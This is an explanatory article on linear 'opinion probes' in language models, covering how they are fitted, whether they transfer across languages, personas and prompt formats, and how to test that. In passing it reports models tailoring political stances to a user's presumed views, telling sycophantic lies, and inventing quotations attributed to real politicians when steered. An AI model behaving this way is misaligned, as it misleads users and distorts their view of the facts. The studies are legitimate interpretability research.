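# Generalization of opinion probes across prompt formats, languages, personas and system prompts

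## What is an opinion probe, and what would it mean for one to generalize?

An opinion probe is a simple formula that scores which side of a contested question a language model takes, using the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. Researchers fit the formula on one kind of prompt, such as short English statements given to a chat assistant. The probe generalizes if its score still matches the model's side when the same statement is reworded, translated, or preceded by an instruction to play a character. Direct tests on political opinions are few and recent, and much of the evidence comes from related probes for truth, ethics, or preferences between tasks.

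### Why look inside the model at all

Asking a model directly where it stands on a wealth tax often gets no answer. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six deployed assistants and randomly varied the political identity that the user revealed. On abortion, Google's Gemma gave no position to any user. Anthropic's Claude gave one in 35% of conversations with strongly conservative users and in almost none with other users, while the position OpenAI's GPT gave matched the user's politics.

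When a model does answer, its answer depends on how the question is asked. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, measured this with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions that places a respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to +10. Earlier studies had often given a model the test only once or a few times. Debevc and colleagues gave it to eight open-weight models in 300 configurations per model and condition, varying the language (14 of them), the instruction, the answer format, the order of the options and more. They used the model's probabilities for the four answers directly, so random sampling of answers didn't affect the results.

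Changing the language often shifted a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Changing the wording of the instruction or the answer format also shifted the score, as did having the model write a free-text answer before picking an option. Personas had a much larger effect. On the economic axis, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 by default, +6.94 with a laissez-faire persona and −7.42 with a Marxist one. Debevc and colleagues conclude that a single pass through the questionnaire gives an unreliable estimate of a model's position.

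Half a point is small on a twenty-point scale, and the larger models came out left-libertarian on average, so the answers are not pure noise. But we can't tell from an average over hundreds of configurations what position the model would take on one tax in one conversation. Earlier studies also found that measured positions shift, and *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists paraphrase, label order, persona, the user's identity and the model version among the causes.

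If a model computes a stance before it phrases an answer or declines to give one, reading that computation might reveal the stance when the model's answers leave it unclear. This approach assumes that the model has a single stance to read and that a readout built in one setting means the same thing in another.

### From a prompt to activations

A chat model receives a conversation as a single string. Software joins the system prompt (the instruction that precedes the user's first message), the user's turn and the opening of the assistant's turn, puts special markers at the boundaries, and splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then produces the reply one token at a time.

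At each token the model maintains a running list of numbers, the residual stream. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 entries; in Google's Gemma-3-27B it has 5,376. Every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, slightly simplified, layer $\ell$ computes

$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

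The attention part has many "heads", each of which brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the information already at the token. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list at one chosen layer and token, although some researchers, including Kim and colleagues, use the output of a single attention head instead.

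Because attention runs in only one direction, the activation at a token can depend on everything before it but nothing after it. A system prompt or ten turns of earlier conversation can therefore change the activations at every word of the statement that follows, even when the statement's wording is identical. A probe can't read the statement separately from its framing, because both are encoded in the same activations.

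### The formula and three ways to fit it

A linear probe computes

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. Multiply each number by its weight, add up the products, add $b$. The list $w$ is the probe's direction: activations that lie further along it score higher. Everything interesting is in how researchers choose $w$, and that depends mostly on what sort of label they have.

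For a numerical label the usual choice is ridge regression, which finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimize

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The left-hand part penalizes wrong predictions and the right-hand part penalizes large weights, with $\lambda$ setting how strongly. Kim and colleagues prompted models to generate a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress. For $y$, they used the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard measure of ideology computed from voting records that runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The best single probe on Llama-2-7b-chat achieved a rank correlation of 0.854 between its predictions and the actual scores for politicians it had not been fitted on. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used the same method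 for a preference probe. They had a model choose between pairs of tasks, condensed the choices into one utility number per task, and fitted the probe to those numbers.

With a two-way label, such as support or oppose, researchers tend to use logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability,

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

and picks the $w$ and $b$ that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights here too. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted their factuality probes this way.

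The third method needs no optimization at all. Average the activations of the supporting examples, average those of the opposing examples, and subtract:

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

If the examples come in matched pairs, whatever the two examples in a pair share cancels out (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*).

Logistic regression and class means can give almost the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosine similarities (1 means identical direction, 0 means unrelated) of 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion on two models. For honesty on one of them, where the two classes overlapped more, the similarity was 0.80. The methods also differ in how much the direction depends on the examples used. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different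 Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared directions fitted on separate halves of the training topics. For one model reading English, agreement between the halves was 0.86 for class means and 0.52 for logistic-regression weights. This is some reason to prefer class means for finding a direction that carries over to new material, although a direction can be wrong even if it is reproducible.

Any fitting method can easily produce a probe that is accurate on its training prompts. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) fitted a classifier to 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive, with activations of up to 4,096 numbers each. With that many numbers per prompt, a linear formula can separate almost any split of 48 points, so high accuracy on those prompts shows only that they are separable. Testing on held-out prompts helps, but if they share the wording and format of the training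 prompts, a probe that has picked up the format will still pass.

### Choosing a layer and a token

A model with dozens of layers produces thousands of activations on a prompt with dozens of tokens, so researchers have to choose which ones to probe. They usually fit a probe at many layers, score each on held-out examples, and keep the best. Gilg and colleagues found that their preference probe on Gemma-3-27B correlated with held-out utilities at about 0.6 at layer 2 and peaked at about 0.83 on a plateau between layers 26 and 35. Probes from the early layers pointed in nearly unrelated directions to those from the late ones, so a probe applies only to the layer it was fitted on and those close to it.

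The choice of layer can also make a probe seem to generalize better than it does. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) found that persona-specific structure in Llama 3.1 8B forms only past the halfway point of the network. A probe at an earlier layer could therefore look robust to personas only because the persona has had little effect there yet.

Many researchers apply the probe to tokens at the boundary between the user's turn and the reply, where the model has processed the whole question and is about to answer. Gilg and colleagues compared three positions at that boundary on Gemma and found that they worked about equally well, and all better than an average over the words of the task. Lampinen and colleagues write "Yes" or "No" into the assistant's turn and apply the probe at that word, which lets them score an answer that the model would never have given. Bajwa and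 Poesio's deception data include a system prompt that calls the assistant honest or deceptive. They exclude the tokens of that instruction because the word alone would reveal the label.

### One statement, five framings

A researcher might fit a probe on a few hundred English statements like "The government should tax large fortunes every year," each followed by "Do you agree?", with no system prompt. The probe reads activations at the last token before the reply, and for this statement a high score means support for the tax. In fixed-probe transfer, the researcher then freezes $w$ and $b$ and applies them to activations from new framings.

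If a framing changes the activation from $x$ to $x'$, the probe's score changes by $w \cdot (x' - x)$. This is zero only if the change in activation is perpendicular to the probe's direction, $w$. The score should stay the same when the framing leaves the model's stance unchanged (invariance) and move with the stance when the framing changes it (tracking). Researchers can measure either property by how the probe ranks statements or by which side of a threshold each statement's score falls on.

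The mildest change is a paraphrase, such as "People with very large fortunes should pay a yearly tax on them." The claim is the same, so a large drop in the score would suggest that $w$ depends on particular words. If the sentence is instead reversed to "The government should leave large fortunes untaxed," the expected score depends on what the probe measures. A model that favors the tax will disagree with this sentence, so the score should stay the same if the probe measures support for the tax, but reverse if it measures agreement with the sentence.

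The next variation keeps the statement but changes the answer format. The prompt now lists four options, lettered A to D from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and asks for a single letter. The last token before the reply now comes right before a letter, so its activation will carry information about which letter to produce as well as about taxes. A habit of choosing a particular option can look like a political opinion. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always picked the first option, regardless of the proposition, would score +4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian half. A sound reading of the model's opinion on the wealth tax should stay the same when the order of the options is reversed.

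In Spanish the statement becomes "El gobierno debería gravar cada año las grandes fortunas", which shares almost no tokens with the original. The probe's score should still match if the model takes the same side in Spanish, but we can't assume it does. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked leading models about 48 Swiss referenda in the country's four national languages, using the government's own texts. Consistency across the languages ranged from 50% for Mistral's model to 98% for GPT-5.4. The translation can also shift the score. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that official versions of the same questionnaire in different languages may not be equivalent. We therefore need the model's answer in Spanish and some confidence in the translation before calling a shifted score a failure of the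 probe.

A system prompt can change the stance outright. Kozlowski and colleagues use the instruction "Respond as an American conservative Republican", under which a model will probably oppose the tax. The probe's score should then shift to opposition if the probe is meant to measure the character's stance, but stay the same if it is meant to measure any view of the model's own beneath the character. Researchers need to specify beforehand which result they expect, because either could be called a success afterwards.

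The last framing contains no instruction. Suppose the model has voiced a factory owner in a story for ten turns and is then asked the question about large fortunes. It may or may not carry the factory owner's views into its answer. Researchers can stage this by replaying a prewritten script, as Lampinen and colleagues do, so that the conversation is identical in every run. Much less context than a role-play can reverse an answer. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 agreed that demands for democracy drove the Arab Spring, then reversed itself when a brief counterargument preceded the question. The researcher therefore has to collect the model's answer at each point in the conversation and check whether the probe's score changes when the answer does.

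### What a transfer test is meant to separate

A probe may work in the framing it was fitted in for any of three reasons. The model may have a stable opinion about the wealth tax, which the probe detects however the question is asked. The probe's score may instead reflect the current persona's evaluation, in which case it will change when the persona does. Or the probe may have picked up some feature of the training prompts' wording or format that happened to correlate with the labels.

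## Whose opinion does a political probe read?

Suppose a user mentions having campaigned for a conservative candidate, pastes in a progressive senator's speech in favor of a yearly tax on large fortunes, and asks the model whether the argument holds up. A researcher scores the activations along a "liberal–conservative" direction and gets a liberal reading. That reading could come from:

- the slant of the text, because the speech uses progressive vocabulary and argues for a progressive policy;
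- the views of a named speaker, because the model associates this senator with the left, whatever the speech says;
- the presumed views of the user, although in this case they would pull the score toward the conservative side;
- the model's own verdict on the tax, which it may or may not be about to give.

Only the verdict is an opinion of the model's. The trouble is that researchers have mostly fitted political probes on data in which several of these go together. Code each one as −1 for liberal and +1 for conservative, and suppose the score is roughly a weighted sum:

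$$s \approx \beta_T T + \beta_S S + \beta_U U + \beta_V V$$

with $T$ for the text, $S$ for the speaker, $U$ for the user and $V$ for the verdict. If conservatives wrote all the conservative texts in the training data and liberals wrote all the liberal ones, $T$ and $S$ are always equal, and the data determine only the sum $\beta_T + \beta_S$. A probe that responds only to wording and a probe that responds only to the author would then do equally well on every example. Held-out examples from the same source don't break the tie, because $T$ equals $S$ there too. And if the researcher never varied the user or recorded what the model itself made of each text, a high held-out score leaves $\beta_U$ and $\beta_V$ open.

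Probes for truth have a similar problem. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) examined methods that look for a model's knowledge without labels, using only the logical consistency that knowledge should have. The methods found whichever feature was most prominent in the activations, which was often not knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues also expected future methods of this kind to struggle to distinguish what a model knows from what a character it simulates knows. Using labels avoids the prominence problem, but only if the labels mark the property the probe is meant to detect.

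### Probes fitted on politicians' names

Kim and colleagues used 552 prompts that ask for politicians' statements and contain little besides a name. Each prompt ends with an unfinished sentence in the assistant's turn about what the politician said in 2019, cut off after "said that". They recorded the output of every attention head on each prompt. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers of 32 heads, so they fitted 1,024 separate ridge probes for that model, and did the same for Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b.

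The labels were DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists compute from a table of how every member voted on every bill. They look for the positions that best predict the votes, so members who vote alike end up close together.

Kim and colleagues fitted each probe on half of the politicians, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They measured success with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). The best head scored 0.854 on Llama, 0.846 on Mistral and 0.861 on Vicuna. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the correlation to between 0.86 and 0.89. Small neural networks did about as well as the linear formula, which suggests that the models encode the information linearly.

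With over a thousand probes per model, some might fit any set of labels. Kim and colleagues therefore shuffled the scores among the politicians and refitted the probes, and the correlation fell to about 0.15. They also replaced each score $y$ with $\sin(10y)$, which is still systematic but no longer orders the politicians from left to right. With these labels, the best heads reached a correlation of only about 0.55.

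Shuffling is a weak control, though. A score that separated the two parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would already have a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with DW-NOMINATE if the parties were equally large and every Republican stood to the right of every Democrat, which is nearly true of recent Congresses. So most of the 0.85 could come from distinguishing the parties, and only the remainder is evidence of anything finer. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) also cites a finding by the political scientists Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks that when parties are strongly polarized, a single dimension fits the votes well even if legislators disagree along several. A probe that predicts DW-NOMINATE may therefore have learned party lines in Congress rather than a general left–right scale of beliefs.

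A more basic worry is that a model might simply have memorized the DW-NOMINATE scores of famous politicians, since the scores are public and probably appear in the training data. Kim and colleagues raised this worry and gave two replies.

In one test, Kim and colleagues had the models write essays on issues such as immigration and abortion, and applied the probes unchanged to each token. No politician's name set the perspective, yet the scores made sense, turning liberal where the text said that immigrants bring benefits and conservative where it called abortion the termination of a human life. This result, which they present as qualitative, counts against the explanation that the scores were memorized. It also counts against reading the probe as a measure of the model's own verdict. Some of the essays were balanced surveys, and the score changed as the text moved from one side's arguments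 to the other's. The model's own view of abortion presumably didn't change between two clauses of a summary, so the score was following whichever side's case the model was presenting.

For the other reply, Kim and colleagues tested 400 American news outlets. They prompted the models for a statement from a news source and ended each prompt with the outlet's name and "reported that". Their labels were ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst score individual articles. Without any refitting, the average prediction from the 32 heads that had worked best for politicians correlated with the outlets' slant at 0.798 on Llama, 0.764 on Mistral and 0.720 on Vicuna.

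This is fixed-probe transfer. News outlets have no DW-NOMINATE scores for the models to have memorized. The models may well have learned each outlet's reputation, however, and the prompt is still a name in a fixed wrapper. The result is strong evidence that a shared direction encodes which political side a named source belongs to, but the prompts didn't ask for the models' own opinions of the sources.

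The Llama probes transferred less well to parties outside the United States. Kim and colleagues tested them on 411 such parties, using left–right scores from the Manifesto Project, a database of party programs. The correlation was 0.531 overall. It reached 0.92 for New Zealand and Australia, 0.88 for Canada and 0.85 for the United Kingdom, but was weak elsewhere and negative in some countries. A direction fitted on Congress seems to carry over to some party systems but not reliably to others. This may be because those systems resemble the American one or because the model's training data covers them in English, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

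### What steering adds

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects what the models write. While a model completed the sentence "Regarding [issue], I believe that", they added a multiple of the probe's weights to the output of each chosen head, at every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,w$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical spread of that head's activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength, from −30 (liberal) to +30 (conservative). Beyond that range, fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent. They generated 1,134 essays on nine issues and had GPT-4o rate the slant of each, after checking its ratings on a small sample against those of ten people from across the political spectrum. When they steered 64 or more heads, the correlation between $\alpha$ and the rated slant was 0.607 for Llama, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. On Llama, steering worked in the first 21 layers but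 had almost no effect in the later ones.

Steering along the direction changes sentences that begin with "I believe", so the direction isn't a passive by-product. The change could be one of opinion, but a direction that makes a model write like a conservative politician would have the same effect, and one of the examples fits that explanation better. Kim and colleagues gave Llama a neutral summary of the ADVANCE Act, an American nuclear energy law too recent to be in its training data. The model endorsed the law whichever way it was steered, but gave different reasons. It cited emissions and marginalized communities under liberal steering, and security and dependence on Russia and China under conservative steering.

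The probe's zero point doesn't indicate the model's own position either. Across unsteered essays on the same nine issues, the average token score was slightly conservative for all three models, most of all for Mistral (0.143). In the steering experiment, the unsteered essays were liberal on average. The prompts differed, so this comparison is loose, but it doesn't support treating a positive score as a conservative opinion.

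### A probe fitted on politicians' tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, objected that a vote score contains no information about how partisans talk, and trained probes on their words instead. The data were 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023, each labeled with the author's party. Tam ran them through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and fitted a logistic-regression probe to the residual stream at every layer. The probes did little better than chance in the earliest layers, but their AUROC stayed above 0.92 from layer 14 on. It was 0.945 (0.935 in cross-validation) at layer 18, which Tam chose for steering.

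Tam also simply asked the model for the party of each tweet's author. It was right 64.4% of the time.

These figures use different metrics. Accuracy is the share of tweets labeled correctly, while AUROC is the chance that a random Republican tweet scores above a random Democratic one. Some tweets carry no partisan signal, such as Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus", and Tam points out that these lower accuracy more than AUROC. Suppose 30% of tweets are uninformative and get a middling score, while the rest are perfectly separable. The model has to guess on the 30%, so accuracy stops at 85%. AUROC would still be 0.955, because the ranking of a pair is random only when both tweets are uninformative.

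Uninformative tweets explain only part of the gap. To hold accuracy down to 64.4% on their own, they would have to make up about 71% of the tweets, and then the AUROC couldn't exceed 0.75, whereas the probe reached 0.945. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the labels, because the probe was fitted on a huge number of tweets labeled by party, while the model answered a bare question. The probe could learn that a certain topic or turn of phrase went with one party in those years, even if the model doesn't make that connection when asked. If tweets by the same politician appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can also use each politician's style. The high AUROC therefore shows that the activations contain information about party, but not that the model has identified the party and isn't reporting it.

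The way Tam fitted the direction mattered a great deal. Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one gave an AUROC of only 0.715 at the same layer. Tam infers that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. That may be so, but the successful probe is also a single direction, and there is a plainer explanation. A difference of means takes no account of how much activations vary for other reasons, such as topic or length. If both parties' activations form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best direction is

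$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_R - \mu_D)$$

and the plain difference $\mu_R - \mu_D$ is as good only when the remaining variation is equal in all directions. Take just two numbers from the activation. Suppose that party shifts each of them by 1 on average, and that within a party the first has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second a standard deviation of 3. The difference of means weights them equally, so the noisy number swamps the clean one and the AUROC is about 0.68. Weights that favor the clean number reach 0.92. Class means may be the more reproducible choice across training samples, but on these tweets they would have reproduced a poor direction.

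None of this shows whose politics the probe detects. Republicans wrote the Republican-sounding tweets, so the writer's party and the slant of the text are correlated, and the model never had to agree or disagree with anything. Tam describes the direction as how the model encodes its users' political identity, and argues that the model tailors its answers to match, although the experiments didn't vary the user.

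Tam's steering results are as ambiguous as those of Kim and colleagues. On 150 sentence openings, steering along the direction sometimes reversed the conclusion. "Medicare for All would" led to praise for equitable coverage when steered left and to "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. In other cases, the speakers or sources changed but the conclusion did not. Both versions of a sentence about repealing Obamacare opposed repeal, but one quoted a Democratic politician and the other cited medical associations. The model also invented quotations and attributed them to real people on the matching side. A direction that selects speakers and sources for a side would produce all of these effects, and it would reverse a conclusion whenever the two sides disagree about it.

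The follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), gives more reason to doubt that the score is a political verdict. Tam applied the same direction to 84 sentence openings, on topics ranging from abortion and Medicare to how best to cook a steak. The Instruct model's scores clustered around 0.169, nearly all of them on the Republican side. On the original tweets, Republicans had averaged 0.080 and Democrats −0.086, so the openings scored as more Republican than the average Republican tweet. Yet the model's completions were balanced lists of perspectives with no discernible lean. Tam doesn't know what causes the offset. The openings are a different kind of text from the tweets, and such a difference can shift every score by the same amount without any change in politics.

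### The user's presumed views

Tam's claim about users is plausible, though the tweets can't establish it. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), researchers fitted linear probes on synthetic conversations to look for a model's representation of the user's age, gender, education and social status. They didn't include politics, but *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two models reliably identified people's political alignment from forum posts, including posts that weren't about politics.

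A probe may therefore respond to what the model has inferred about the user. This is hard to detect in ordinary data because models tend to shift their stance toward the user's. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a biography that called the user liberal moved the stance of every model with enough data in the liberal direction, and a conservative biography moved every model in the conservative direction. Because the user's presumed view and the model's stance change together, a probe for either will look like a probe for the other. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) notes that the user's stance is also hard to separate from the prompt's, because a neutral user can ask for a one-sided piece of writing.

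### Knowing what a group thinks

Some researchers fit probes to other people's opinions on purpose. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (ICLR 2026), Jahanparast, Hong and Chang studied how well language models can stand in for survey respondents. For each of 22 American demographic groups, their probes predict what share of the group picks each answer to a survey question. The predictions were 52–66% closer to the real answers than the models' own outputs were. Information about the groups' opinions appears quickly in the middle layers. The researchers trace the shortfall in the outputs to the unembedding, the final step that converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next token. When they changed features specific to a group, the outputs moved toward or away from that group's answers.

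The probes recover knowledge about opinions, so this result doesn't show that models have opinions they don't express. The labels are real people's answers and don't depend on which side the model would take. The same activations let a probe predict the answers of two groups that disagree, and a model can't hold both views. Similarly, a pollster's forecast of how retired homeowners will vote on a property tax doesn't tell us how the pollster will vote. To learn whether such a probe also reflects the model's own stance, a researcher would have to remove the group from the prompt and compare the probe's readings with the model's own answers.

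The model may not use this knowledge when it answers on a group's behalf. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied 169 narrowly defined groups in Mistral-7B, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. At some attention heads, groups that answer surveys alike also had similar activations (the correlation reached 0.63 after correction for picking the best heads). But replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. The clearest causal effect was for one of the kinds of group that the activations represented least faithfully. A probe fitted to a single head came 21–31% closer to the survey than the model's answers did, yet recovered almost nothing of how the groups ranked on any particular question. An opinion probe can likewise read information that the model's answer doesn't depend on.

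Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, turned this kind of knowledge into election forecasts, which they call mechanistic forecasting. They first fitted a probe for each party, using the parties' positions in online voting guides. The probes scored above 96% on held-out statements on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They then searched the MLPs for "value vectors", which are fixed lists of numbers that the network adds to the residual stream in varying amounts. They kept the vectors that pointed in a similar direction to a party's probe and affected the probability of the party's name.

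Next they described voters by traits such as age, education, income and views on immigration, in ten wordings each, and measured how strongly each description activated each party's vectors. They averaged the activations over many such voters to estimate vote shares, which they compared with election surveys from six countries. Across seven models, these estimates were often closer to the surveys than those from the models' output probabilities. The gains were largest for traits like age and education in the United States and Britain, and where the output probabilities were spread over many options.

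Ball and colleagues state that their findings don't imply that language models hold political beliefs, and they describe the activations as learned associations between kinds of people and parties. One of their checks shows why the vectors can affect the output without implying such beliefs. When they scaled up a party's vectors while the model answered questions such as which ice cream flavor a described person would order, the party's name became a more likely next word. The vectors promote a word, and a model can be more inclined to write a party's name without favoring the party.

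### A design that would separate them

A better test starts with labels for the model's own verdict. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe has this advantage because they fitted it to the model's choices between tasks. For politics, researchers could adapt the procedure in *Whose Side Are You On?*, which covers 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. The model identifies the stance each post expresses, then reports whether it supports that stance, opposes it, is neutral or is unsure. Comparing its answers across five direct wordings of the question and two open-ended replies shows which are consistent enough to keep. Each text then has one label for its slant and another for the model's response to it.

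Two labels aren't enough if they always match. If a model takes the liberal side on every issue, endorsing liberal posts and rejecting conservative ones, its verdict is always liberal, and no probe fitted on those posts can learn to detect a change in it. A researcher needs issues on which the model sides with conservatives, or a way to change its verdict without changing the statement. Each row of the table changes one thing in the earlier example of the speech about large fortunes.

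| Prompt | Text | Speaker | User | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive senator's speech, conservative user, model favors the tax | liberal | liberal | conservative | liberal |
| Same speech, credited to a conservative senator | liberal | conservative | conservative | liberal |
| Same speech, liberal user | liberal | liberal | liberal | liberal |
| Same speech, after an argument that turns the model against the tax | liberal | liberal | conservative | conservative |

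The verdict column has to come from the model's answers, collected separately for each row, because a new speaker or user may also change the verdict. A probe that reads the verdict should score the first three prompts about the same and the fourth as more conservative.

The fourth prompt has a flaw of its own. The added argument is itself a conservative text, so a probe for text slant could move too. The remedy is to put the same kind of argument in front of many statements, some where it changes the model's verdict and some where it doesn't, and compare how far the score moves:

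$$D = \text{average change where the verdict flips} - \text{average change where it stays}$$

If the probe only picks up the conservative words in the argument, its output should shift by about the same amount in both groups, so $D$ should be near zero. $D$ should be clearly positive if the probe tracks the model's verdict. A model is likely to change its verdict on the statements it was least confident about, so the researcher should also match the two groups on how strongly the model initially agreed.

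Research on beliefs about facts shows that a design of this kind can work. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used false-belief stories, in which a character believes something that the reader knows to be untrue, so the two hold different beliefs about the same story. According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes on the attention heads of two 7-billion-parameter models could detect both beliefs. The readings of what was true in the story were fairly stable, but the readings of the character's belief changed with variations in the prompt that shouldn't have mattered. Readings from such stories can be checked because the writer decides what is true in them. For a wealth tax, a reading can only be checked against the model's own answer, which can change with the wording of the question.

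## How is transfer tested, and what counts as a pass?

Suppose a researcher has fitted a probe on short English statements with no system prompt. Call this framing A. To find out whether the probe works in a new framing, B, the researcher should:

1. choose the layer, the token, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ using examples from A only;
2. freeze all of these, along with any rescaling of the activations and the threshold that separates support from opposition;
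3. run the model on new statements in framing B and record the activations at the same layer and token;
4. collect the model's answers in B to find out which side it takes there;
5. score the activations with the frozen probe and compare the scores with those answers.

It's easy to break step 1 without noticing. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) fitted truth probes on medical exam questions in textbook prose, then applied them to questions rewritten in the style of a patient, a clinician's notes or an internet user. The average AUROC was 0.775 on textbook prose and 0.095 lower on the other styles. But they picked the best layer for each style by its test results, which uses labels from B. The drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.160 depending on the rule for choosing a layer.

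Step 4 is harder for opinions than for facts. Mishra and colleagues could carry their labels over from A to B because a medical claim stays true when rewritten in slang, but a model's stance can change with the framing, so the researcher has to measure it again. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) did this for sycophantic lies in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They asked a model science questions with no context, then again with a biography of an expert user who favored a particular answer. They counted an answer as a sycophantic lie only if the model had abandoned its own earlier answer to agree with the user. For political statements, the researcher should also report how many the model declined to give a stance on in each framing.

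It also helps to change one thing at a time, because if several things change together, you can't tell which one caused a drop in performance. Mishra and colleagues found that moving to new medical specialties lowered AUROC by only 0.031, while moving to a different exam collection lowered it by 0.21. When they rewrote some questions from that collection in the style of the training questions, AUROC barely changed (0.559 against 0.561), so question format didn't cause the larger drop.

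The text added by an instruction could affect the activations regardless of what the instruction means. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that one truth probe fitted on arithmetic transferred weakly to factual statements when the prompt had no instruction, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt asked the model to judge whether the statement was true. The researchers tried control prompts to check that the extra tokens didn't cause the improvement. A persona test needs a similar control, such as a neutral instruction of the same length.

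### Refitting the probe and comparing directions

A researcher could instead fit a new probe in B. If the new probe works, B's activations contain information about the stance, but that isn't evidence that the original probe works in B. Nor does a failed transfer show that the two framings have nothing in common. Ying and colleagues fitted truth probes on one kind of statement at a time, such as definitions or facts about fiction, and these performed close to chance on sycophantic lies. A probe fitted on all the kinds together did well on every one, so there was a direction that worked for all of them, even though fitting on one kind at a time had not found it.

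Refitting still helps by providing a score to compare against. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether probes for harmful requests transfer between models rather than framings. Tsatsos took each probe from a base model and applied it unchanged to two models trained from that base. The target was the score of a probe fitted on the new model itself.

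AUROC is a poor scale for this comparison because it is compressed near the top. If the scores of both classes are bell-shaped with the same spread, and their averages lie $d$ spreads apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 looks minor, but $d$ falls from 2.33 to 1.81, so the probe has lost more than a fifth of its separation. On the distilled models, which had learned from another model's written reasoning, Tsatsos's transferred probes kept 88–98% of the separation that the models' own probes achieved.

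A probe refitted on the target data is a ceiling for transferred probes only if its training data are good enough. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted truth probes on simple factual statements and applied them to exam questions. These probes generally outperformed probes fitted on the exam questions themselves.

Another shortcut is to fit a probe in each framing and compute the cosine similarity of their directions, without testing either on the other's data, but this can be badly misleading. If activations had just two numbers and the second hardly varied, probes with directions $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ would give almost identical results, because both would rank the examples mostly by the first number. Yet their cosine is −0.8, which makes them look nearly opposite. Real activations have thousands of entries but vary mostly along a small number of directions,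 so probes can differ in many ways that barely affect their results. Gilg and colleagues found that the preference probes they fitted on different personas had an average cosine of only 0.09, even though each probe had some success at predicting the preferences of every other persona.

The remedy is to weight the comparison by how much the activations vary in B:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

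Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of B's activations, and the result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on B. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested both versions on several models and kinds of task. The weighted cosine accounted for at least 93% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 6%. But fitting $w_B$ requires labeled examples from B, which could be used to test the frozen probe directly.

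### When the score should stay put and when it should move

A probe passes an invariance test if its score stays the same when a paraphrase or translation leaves the model's answers unchanged. If a persona changes the answers, and the probe is meant to read the stance the model is currently expressing, its score should change to match, which is what a tracking test measures. A probe whose score never changes will pass every invariance test but fail every tracking test. A probe whose score reverses whenever the prompt contains an instruction might pass a tracking test, but it will fail when an instruction leaves the stance unchanged.

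The numbers in this table are invented. By default, the model supports two policies and opposes two. A new answer format leaves these stances unchanged, while a persona reverses all four.

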